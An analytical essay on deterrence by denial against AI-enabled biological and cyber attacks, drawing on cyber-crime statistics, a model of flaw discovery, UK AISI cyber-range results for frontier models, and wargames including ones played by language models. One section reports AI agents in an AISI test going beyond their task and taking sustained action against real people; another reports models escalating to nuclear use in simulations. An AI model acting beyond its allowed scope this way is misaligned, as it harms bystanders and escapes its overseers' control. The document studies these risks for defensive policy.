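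Resilience adds little that is new to the theory of deterrence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define denial as preventing an adversary from obtaining capabilities or "achieving its objectives". They say resilience works by reducing an adversary's confidence that an attack will "succeed, scale, or deliver strategic benefits". An attacker who gets no strategic benefit has failed to achieve its objectives, so resilience is denial by their own definition, specifically the kind that limits harm. The rest of their framework consists of access controls, which are also denial, and attribution, which makes punishment easier. Their criticism of denial is a criticism of relying on access controls alone.

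There are good reasons to build resilience even if it deters nobody. It helps against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, and it does not require the defender to know who will attack or with what.

Evidence that biological defence deters attackers is harder to find. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues predict, in the chapter that sets out the framework, that their proposals would "systematically reduce adversary confidence" if carried out at scale. They reason that attacks become less attractive as targets become harder to exploit and quicker to recover. This reasoning is sound, but the chapter gives no example of an attacker who abandoned a plan because the target could recover. The nearest historical case is smallpox, which the Soviet military reportedly found more attractive as a weapon once countries stopped vaccinating.

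### What the attacker wants

RAND's strategy divides attackers by their resources. A lack of materials or information might stop an individual, while RAND thinks a state has to be persuaded that an attack will have greater drawbacks and achieve less. An attacker's aim matters as much as its resources.

Resilience works best against an attacker who wants a military result by a certain date. Suppose a state plans to invade an island and needs at least 40% of the staff at a nearby air base to be ill on the day. The attack would make 50% of them ill without defences, but only 25% with masks, early treatment and replacement crews. The base could still operate, so the attack would lose nearly all its military value, and it might also warn the defender that an invasion was coming. The state's planners may be able to learn about such preparations, since armed forces practise them in exercises.

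An attacker who wants as many deaths as possible has no such threshold. If the same defences halve the deaths, the attack keeps half its value, which may still be enough for a group with no better alternative. The record suggests that killing many people with biological weapons is hard. Graham and colleagues cite a count of 33 bioterrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. Many attacks may have gone unnoticed, but a group that studied this record would have reason to prefer guns and bombs. Most of those attacks met little organised defence, so the low toll mainly reflects how difficult the weapons were to make and use. Better defences would therefore matter most if AI made this less difficult.

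Somebody who wants to spread fear may gain almost as much from a small attack as from a large one. The anthrax letters of 2001 closed a Senate office building for three months. A drug stockpile would not have prevented the closure, and handing out antibiotics was part of the alarm. Faster tests might have allowed the building to reopen sooner and shown more people that they were safe. That would have reduced what the sender achieved, but probably not enough to make sending the letters look pointless.

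## What cyber conflict shows about defence against AI-enabled attack

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers can seldom observe how attackers respond to defences. Cyberattacks happen every day, and some attackers already use AI. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. All three presumably had better security than an ordinary business, but that did not deter these attackers.

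### Why a strong network may not discourage attackers

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects eighteen arguments about who has the advantage in cyberspace, nine for attackers and nine for defenders, and finds no single answer. Several bear on deterrence. A navy needs a long time to replace a lost submarine, but hackers can quickly replace a lost server or fake account. They can therefore make many attempts, and each one raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Few hackers expect punishment, because criminals often live in countries that shield them from foreign police and governments can deny any involvement.

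Defenders also struggle to show how good their defences are, because a well-protected network can look much like a badly protected one until somebody tries to break in. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, are among the few measures defenders can safely advertise.

Skilled attackers do lose something when an attack fails. Lohn notes that a failed attack may let defenders disrupt the attacker's servers and warn other organisations what to look for. Stuxnet relied on four zero days, software flaws not yet known to the software's makers, and Microsoft fixed them after researchers analysed the weapon. A government with one valuable zero day has a good reason not to risk it on a network where someone might notice the attack. AI could weaken this reason by making new flaws easier to find.

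The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* compares deterring cyberattacks to deterring crime, which governments can only partly prevent, rather than to deterring nuclear war, where they aim to prevent every attack. By that standard, a defence succeeds if it makes attacks less common. This is sensible for fraud and extortion, but inadequate for wartime attacks on a country's power grid, where a single success could do serious harm.

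### Denial by going after the attacker

*Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (Lonergan, 2021) argues that threats of punishment suit nuclear weapons much better than cyberweapons. The effects of a cyberattack are hard to predict and often temporary. A state that describes its cyberweapon to frighten an enemy also helps the enemy fix the flaw the weapon exploits. The paper therefore favours deterrence by denial.

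Their version of denial includes better security but centres on operations against hackers' servers, tools and organisations, much as an army defends a border by fighting invaders as well as by building walls. American cyber specialists have searched allied networks, including Estonia's in 2020, for intruders, and the US military publishes samples of foreign malware so that security companies can block it. In January 2021 police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to one another. Operations like these make attacks less likely to succeed and force attackers to spend time and money rebuilding.

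Such operations can protect people without deterring attackers. Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the police operation. The seizure protected many people in the meantime by taking away the criminals' equipment, but it would have deterred them only if they had decided that rebuilding was not worth the trouble. Borghard and Lonergan could reply that deterrence is a matter of degree and that a group which spends ten months rebuilding attacks less. But the group would be attacking less because it had no servers, not because it had been persuaded to.

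The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett favour many of the same operations but doubt that deterrence can work against the constant, low-level attacks typical of cyberspace. They argue that rival states' networks are always in contact, so a state should keep operating against its rivals to shape what they can do, without expecting them to hold back. The record of Emotet fits this view at least as well as Borghard and Lonergan's.

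A more serious objection is that active denial can look like an attack. Lohn points out that a government that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder is watching for signs of an attack or intends to cripple the network. Rewriting software to remove its flaws avoids this problem because it doesn't require entering a rival's systems. Active denial is therefore a better choice against criminals than against a great power, which could mistake a defensive operation inside its military networks for the start of a war.

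### What attackers do when defences improve

Published figures from security companies and banks show that when one method became harder, many attackers switched to others, as also happened after airports installed metal detectors.

Hackers used to rely heavily on macros, small programs inside Office documents that can install malware. Microsoft announced that it would block macros in files from the internet, and began doing so in 2022. The security company Proofpoint found that between October 2021 and June 2022, attacks using macros fell by about 66%, while the use of other file types that could get round the block rose by nearly 175%. Some hackers probably switched before the block reached most users, which would mean they follow news about defences and believe it.

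British banks introduced payment cards with chips and PINs between 2004 and 2006. Fraud in British shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008, according to the banks' trade association. Fraud by phone, post and internet rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Online shopping also grew quickly in those years, so criminals might have moved there even without the new cards.

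Harder targets can also lead attackers to spend more. The company Crowdfense buys zero days and resells them to governments. In 2019 it offered up to $3 million for a way into a phone, and by 2024 it was offering $5–7 million for a way into an iPhone. Better phone security is a likely reason for the increase, although stronger demand could also have raised the price. The higher price shuts out many criminals, but governments can still afford it.

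Google counted 75 zero days that attackers used in 2024, down from 98 in 2023. Attacks on browsers and phones fell most. The share of zero days in business products, especially security and networking equipment, rose from 37% to 44%. The overall fall is encouraging, but annual counts can vary by chance, and these include only the flaws that someone detected attackers using.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, offers the clearest test of resilience. Organisations that keep good backups can restore their files without paying. According to Coveware, a company that negotiates with the gangs, the share of its clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% in late 2024. From late 2019, many gangs responded by also stealing data and threatening to publish it, which backups cannot prevent. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that total payments fell from $1.25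 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Resilience and police operations had cut the gangs' income but had not reduced their attacks, since the gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year.

Russia has been just as persistent against Ukraine. Its hackers cut off electricity to parts of the country in 2015 and 2016. Ukrainian defenders stopped an attempt to do so again in April 2022, but the hackers caused another power cut that October and disabled Ukraine's largest mobile phone network in December 2023. A country at war has little reason to give up after one failed cyberattack. Russia also attacked power stations with missiles, so cyber defences alone could not have prevented power cuts.

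Like Huth's list of crises, these figures leave out anyone who decided not to try. They are least informative about governments, which keep their operations secret. Even a complete count of attempts could mislead, because better security could increase the number of attempts while reducing the number of break-ins. This could happen if hackers used to need two attempts to break into a company and now need ten.

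Experiments could answer some of these questions. In a study published in 2014, the criminologist David Maimon and three colleagues set up computers for hackers to break into and displayed a warning on some of them, chosen at random. The warning shortened intruders' stays but did not make them leave at once or return less often. Because the warning threatened legal consequences, the experiment tested deterrence by punishment rather than by denial. Researchers could test denial in a similar experiment by varying the strength of the defences and recording which computers hackers left alone.

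### When more effort helps the defender

AI can search software for flaws on behalf of either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides search harder. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D and fixes them. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

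S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the fraction the defender has missed. The term min(N, A) means that nobody can find more flaws than there are.

Suppose a system has ten flaws. If the attacker and defender each find one, they will probably find different ones, so S, the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't fixed, is 0.9. If each finds five, S rises to 2.5. If each finds all ten, S falls to zero because the defender has fixed everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling", because extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

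Deterrence depends less on the expected number of flaws than on the attacker's chance of having enough of them. A simple attack might need one flaw, while an attack on a network with several layers of protection might need three. The table assumes that each side finds exactly the number of flaws shown, at random.

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Expected number known only to the attacker | Chance the attacker has at least one | Chance the attacker has at least three |
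|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% | 29% |
| 5 | 2.5 | Over 99% | 50% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If a system has ten flaws and the defender has fixed nine, an attacker who needs only one and has searched equally hard still has a 90% chance of success. The defender therefore gets almost no deterrent effect until the last flaw is fixed. If the attack needs three flaws, the attacker's chances start to fall much sooner, and fixing eight makes the attack impossible. Layers of protection, which force an attacker to find several flaws, therefore make a thorough search for flaws much more useful as a deterrent.

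The pattern depends on the attacker having a limited number of ways in. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect it with missiles, because a defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, about 10 of 100 missiles will get past 100 interceptors, and about 100 of 1,000 missiles will get past 1,000 interceptors.

Software may not have a limited number of flaws, since developers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add five a month and the defender finds and fixes half of all existing flaws each month. The number left at the end of a month settles at five, however long the defender keeps going. If the defender fixes 90%, it settles at about 0.6. The defender can get close to zero, but only by finding and fixing flaws quickly relative to the rate at which developers add them.

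Searching for flaws also helps defenders more when they find the same ones as attackers. A 2017 RAND study of secret zero days found that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of them within a year, so a defender's search would have found few of the flaws an attacker held. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, which would help defenders. If attacker and defender used identical AI models in the same way, the defender might find nearly everything the attacker found. An attacker who knew this would have a reason to use a different model or search in unusual places.

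Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it unclear whether automating the search for software flaws will help attackers or defenders in the short term. They expect it to help defenders in the long term, if the tools can ever find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They also assume in their model that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, a software company has to write a patch and its customers have to install it. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed it yet.

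### How well AI can attack networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026), published in May, measures models by the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The estimates for the newest models are imprecise because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

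AISI also builds imitation company networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Completing the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them, so AISI did not test whether they could break in.

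On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), which describes a harder test. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, broke through in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in just over five hours.

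The test still left out some important defences. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion, that the network was small and that the models had an unintended head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results did not show that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he added that Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks.

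A security team could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If an attack takes 32 steps, like the one in The Last Ones, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step, the attacker has only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the chance of noticing each step is 10%, the attacker's chance falls to about 3%. But noticing an intruder helps only if someone acts in time, and a five-hour attack that starts at night could be over before the morning shift arrives.

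The low cost of these attempts makes attackers harder to deter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) puts the cost of a long run on one of AISI's networks at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A similar run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Suppose a criminal would gain $20,000 from a successful attack, does not fear arrest and has no better use for the money. An attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 0.4% at $85 a run, or about 0.006% at $1.19.

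Real attacks cost more than this, because criminals also need a way in, a way to hide and a way to collect the money. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did not get as far into the network as the more expensive models. Even so, a defence that stops 99% of attempts would not deter this criminal at either price. Defenders may do better by raising the criminal's other costs. Lohn suggests that server rental companies could slow attackers by checking who their customers are.

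### How long a defender's lead lasts

Companies that keep their most capable models private can let defenders use them before attackers have anything as good. AISI treats the gap between private and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as private models that came out four to seven months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months.

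The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and that its safeguards did not block offensive ones. But a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), rated it significantly below the most recent private models. This suggests that open-weight developers had not quickly matched the jump made by Mythos Preview in April. If the gap between open-weight and private models stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027.

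Some defenders can fix most of their known flaws in that time. Suppose an organisation learns of 1,000 flaws in its systems and fixes half of those remaining every month. It has about 63 left after four months and about 8 after seven. An organisation that takes six months to fix half would still have about 630 after four months and 445 after seven. Early access to AI would help this slower organisation find its flaws, but would not give it the engineers to fix them. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, but it doesn't report how many they fix before attackers catch up.

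The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor. It also wants them to be able to isolate a damaged system and restore it while essential services continue. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that the necessary tools already exist but the urgency is new.

A temporary lead for defenders is more likely to delay attackers than to deter them. A criminal who expects a better model in six months can wait for it. But if defenders use those six months to make repairs, most of the easy targets may be gone when the model arrives. The lead would then have deterred some attacks.

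Giving defenders early access to AI tools could also cause some attacks to happen sooner. Suppose a government has a secret way into a rival's power grid, which would be worth 100 in a war next year or 40 if used now. It would normally wait. But if the rival's engineers are about to get an AI tool with an 80% chance of finding the flaw, waiting is worth only 20 on average, so the government does better to attack now. Lohn notes that AI could also reduce this pressure, because an attacker who can quickly find another way in has less reason to use the first one before losing it. The pressure is greatest when only defenders have the new tools, which is what early access is meant to achieve.

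### AI agents that attack without orders

So far, a person has decided to attack and AI has helped. But in the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had done things during tests that nobody had asked them to do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its own case, in which agents with internet access went beyond their task during a cyber test and took sustained action against real people.

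No criminal or government had weighed the risks of these actions, so there was nobody for a threat of punishment to deter. Lohn writes that repeated failure discourages human attackers but that reliable, independent AI attackers "truly would not be discouraged". Suppose an agent loses nothing by trying, gives no weight to punishment and sees no value in doing anything else. In the decision model, C, qP and S are then all zero, so its break-even chance of success is also zero and it will attack unless it thinks success is impossible.

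Few real agents are quite like this. An agent that can use only a limited amount of computing may give up on a well-protected machine and try another because the other offers a better chance of finishing its assigned task. Denial can therefore influence an agent that feels no fear or frustration. But an agent that finds its intended target too difficult may switch to one that its operators never meant it to attack.

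The people who build and run AI agents can still be deterred, since they could lose money, their reputations and sometimes their freedom. Stronger penalties could make them test agents more carefully. But penalties would not stop an agent that had already begun to misbehave, and its operators may not have foreseen the misbehaviour.

AISI responded to its own incident by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, restricting internet access, monitoring agents as they work and reconsidering how it designs tests. These measures limit what an agent can do or how long it can act unnoticed, so they would work equally well on an agent that ignored every warning.

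AI agents could be easier to deter than people because defenders could test how they respond to different defences. Lohn suggests that a defender could do this with a copy of the attacking agent or a similar model. Researchers could repeat Maimon's experiment thousands of times, changing the warning or the strength of the defences to see when the agent gives up. The results would be much better evidence than anyone has about a foreign government's plans, but they might soon be out of date, because an attacker could change the agent's instructions the next day.

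## What wargames and expert panels show

Nobody can experiment on a foreign government to test whether strong defences deter it, and states attack with AI or engineered pathogens too rarely for a count of attempts to be informative. Officials therefore rely on expert panels and on wargames, in which people act out the decisions of governments or armies in an invented crisis.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, an opponent thinks of some of those things. Games can also show which signals players notice or misread, and which arguments win in a cabinet meeting. They are much less useful for estimating how often deterrence works. If ten teams play a crisis and none of them attacks, the true attack rate among such teams could still be as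 high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real leaders may also behave differently from the players.

Many games also leave out the attacker's decision whether to attack, which is the decision deterrence is meant to influence. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published the results of 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. These results are useful evidence about whether the defence would hold, but every run began with China invading, so they cannot show whether the prospect of defeat would have stopped China from trying.

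### The National Defense University study

The National Defense University interviewed specialists for its study of biological weapons deterrence and held two roundtables in the winter and spring of 2025 with experts from across the American government and elsewhere. At an exploratory roundtable, it asked participants to discuss three ways to deter an attack: imposing costs, denying benefits and encouraging restraint. Imposing costs means punishment, while encouraging restraint would, in the decision model, make not attacking more attractive.

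The study uses the Pentagon's deterrence framework to look for gaps in the American government's efforts as a whole. It finds that the government lacks an overall strategy and is struggling to keep up with the growing range of capabilities needed to deter biological attacks.

A defender might combine denial with threatened punishment because the threat can protect against an attacker's overconfidence. The hostile state from the earlier example attacks only if it puts its chance of success above 0.6. Suppose a defence leaves it a 0.55 chance, but its planners think they have found a gap and estimate 0.65, so it attacks. If the state expected to lose another 15 through punishment, its break-even chance would rise to 0.75, and it would hold back despite the same mistake.

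Threats of punishment help deter an attack only if the attacker expects someone to trace it. A punishment of 100 with a 15% chance of being caught gives the extra 15 in expected punishment. With a 4% chance it gives only 4, the break-even chance rises to 0.64, and the state attacks. Adding a threat of punishment therefore works better against an open attack in wartime than against an outbreak that might look natural. Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson describe the impression that a government investing heavily in defence does not intend to hit back. An explicit threat could also correct that impression.

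The Pentagon cannot deter biological attacks by itself, according to the study. Denial depends heavily on hospitals, vaccine makers and public health laboratories, which the military does not control. A foreign government judging American defences would look at all of these, so cuts to a health agency could undo some of the effect of a military exercise.

The study carefully records what American specialists think, but it is weaker evidence about adversaries, because the specialists had to infer how foreign planners see American defences. Predictions by individual experts have the same weakness. James Giordano, who directs a centre at the university, writes in *Bold New Bioweapons* (2025) that adversaries are less likely to use biological weapons if there is "credible evidence" that defenders will quickly limit or reverse the effects. He gives no case in which this happened, and neither do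 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues for their similar prediction.

Giordano lists four obstacles to deterrence: uncertain attribution, the spread of biotechnology to small groups, weak and uneven regulation, and disagreement between countries about what research is acceptable. The spread of biotechnology weakens denial as well as punishment, because defenders have to influence many more people, including some they have never heard of. He also wants military planners to run wargames on engineered epidemics, and he wants biotechnology companies to take part in simulated attacks. Such games could test his claim about mitigation if some players could choose whether to attack.

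### Exercises played from the defender's side

In RAND's "Day After" series on artificial general intelligence, which is among the largest recent exercises, players act as the Principals Committee, the senior American officials who advise the president in a crisis. They diagnose the problem, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that RAND ran ten times with a total of 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, a virus that someone created with AI and released by accident causes a pandemic, and several governments and armed groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants decided that the most urgent need was better biological surveillance and early warning.

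This was a sensible choice for limiting harm. But nobody had decided to release the virus, so better surveillance could not have deterred its release. It might have influenced the governments and groups racing to copy the weapon, but the players were on the American side and could only guess how those rivals would react. An exercise like this can test whether officials would communicate a defence clearly, but not whether an adversary would understand the message, which is also one of the Pentagon's four requirements for deterrence.

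The participants' advice depended on their answers to several questions that the exercise could not settle. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". If it mainly helps attackers who already have skills and equipment, defences that worry a state's planners may be enough, but if it turns beginners into capable attackers, defenders also have to deter people who may know nothing about their defences. Another was whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Participants also had to judge where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie. For deterrence by denial, they had to estimate how good a defence must be before an attacker gives up, without any measurements to go by.

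RAND found similar gaps when it held five workshops with experts in AI safety and in deterring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) set out the resulting research agenda in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*. They expect AI to improve detection and crisis response but also to enable more sophisticated weapons. It is still uncertain which effect will be larger and how the two together will affect arms races and stability between the United States and China. They call for better ways to assess risk, manage crises and deter attacks.

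European exercises have also taken the defender's viewpoint. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing an AI-enabled incident. The RAND researcher Rich Girven says that the purpose of the "Day After" exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", and that they record discussions, decisions and moments of hesitation. They serve that purpose well, but an official's confidence in a defence is not evidence of what an enemy would do.

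An exercise's most frightening result can also depend on an assumption. In Dark Winter, an American exercise about a smallpox attack held in June 2001, the organisers assumed that each case would infect ten others, a figure some epidemiologists considered far too high. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each case infects three others. A health service that seems overwhelmed at the higher rate might cope at the lower one, so changing the assumption could reverse someone's conclusion about whether the defences would discourage attackers.

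### Players who can attack

A wargame designed by the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer comes closer to the attacker's decision. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports on 580 players, who worked in teams as the leaders of an invented nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. The researchers gave some teams a cyber exploit, a way to break into the rival's nuclear command system. They told others that their own system had a vulnerability, and did both or neither for the rest.

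The researchers found that teams with an exploit posed a greater danger than vulnerable teams. Teams with an exploit tended to be overconfident in it and plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams did not immediately rush to use their nuclear weapons, though many strategists would expect them to be the most dangerous because a government that might lose control of its weapons has a reason to use them early. They created a different risk by giving commanders advance authority to launch or handing more of the decision to machines.

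These results fit the decision model well, because an exploit raises the perceived chance of success and the teams that had one became bolder. A defender may therefore gain a good deal just by making a rival doubt its exploit, for example by changing networks often and letting the rival know. The wargame did not test this directly, because the researchers varied weaknesses and exploits, not the strength of defences the attacker could see. The players also knew that no one would die if they were wrong.

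In the Tularosa study, an experiment on real computer networks, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues asked more than 130 professional security testers to break into a network over two days. Only some of the networks contained decoys, machines that looked valuable but existed only to waste an intruder's time. The researchers warned some testers, but not others, that they might meet deception. Decoys had the greatest effect on the testers who had been warned.

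Announcing this defence therefore made it more effective, which suggests that openness does not only help attackers. The testers knew that some machines might be fake but not which ones, so they had reason to doubt everything they found. A biological equivalent might be for a city to disclose that it monitors its air and sewage but not where the sensors are. The study has an important limit as a test of deterrence, because the testers had agreed to attack and could not choose to leave the network alone. A follow-up could let them choose between attacking a network with decoys, attacking an ordinary one, and taking a small guaranteed fee, with payment for successful break-ins.

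### Language models as crisis leaders

Human experts are expensive and busy, so some researchers now use language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to strikes. They de-escalated after 18% of the actions that were at least as severe as using a tactical nuclear weapon.

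These figures concern threats and attacks, so they provide evidence about deterrence by punishment but little about denial. Like Huth's results, they cover only crises that had already begun.

Payne's results on deadlines are more relevant, because they concern a player who finds it intolerable not to attack. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, and every time in games it had to win by a fixed turn. A defence that would deter a patient attacker might fail against one who expects to lose by waiting. But there were only a few games of each kind, and Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

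Rates of escalation in such games are unreliable estimates for real governments. The models had eight options for conceding, from a minor concession to complete surrender, and never chose one. Human leaders do concede, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American wargames and found that the officials and officers who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites a comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis and that changes in the scenario significantly affected their answers.

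The rules of a game can also produce what looks like a failure of deterrence. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models compete in a strategy game where each sees only part of the map. Under the later rules, 78% of games took the nuclear route. The researchers first called this a failure of deterrence, but withdrew that description because the game's mechanics explained most of the result. The game gave the losing side no active warning that would have let it answer a launch with its own. They propose adding a warning signal to see whether play changes.

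A similar experiment could test denial. Researchers could run one crisis thousands of times with language models, changing only how strong a defence is and how much the attacker knows about it, and then repeat the most interesting versions with people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends roughly this approach. It suggests using language models to test whether a theory's mechanisms produce coherent behaviour, but warns that the models cannot replace history, formal theory, human experiments or expert surveys.

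### How the simulations compare with the historical record

Schneider and her colleagues could control what their wargame players knew, but the players risked nothing, unlike the leaders Mearsheimer studied, who risked their countries. But Mearsheimer could not vary the defences those leaders faced while keeping everything else the same. Both the wargames and the historical cases suggest that attackers become dangerous when they are confident of a quick success, and Huth's statistics support this. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either would provide alone.

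The agreement between Payne's deadline games and Japan's decision in 1941 is weak evidence of how desperate governments behave. Language models learn from text that includes histories of Pearl Harbor and books by Schelling. A model that attacks as time runs out may be reproducing what it learned from such accounts, so its choice does not independently confirm them.

Expert judgement and the historical record conflict more on biological weapons. Giordano expects good mitigation to discourage attacks, but Cross and Carus do not list an enemy's defences among the main reasons states have started or avoided weapons programmes. Both could be right, since few countries have had biological defences strong enough to influence that decision. In that case, Giordano is predicting how attackers will respond to something new, and the historical record can neither confirm nor rule out the prediction.

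The wargames also give some reason to doubt that fear and uncertainty quickly lead to a first strike. Cold War theorists often worried that they would, but the Cold War ended without one, despite several false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be false. Petrov and the vulnerable teams were being cautious about nuclear war, where a mistake would have been catastrophic. A government that suspects a rival of building superintelligence could begin with a much smaller step, such as secretly sabotaging a data centre, and may need much less certainty before taking it.
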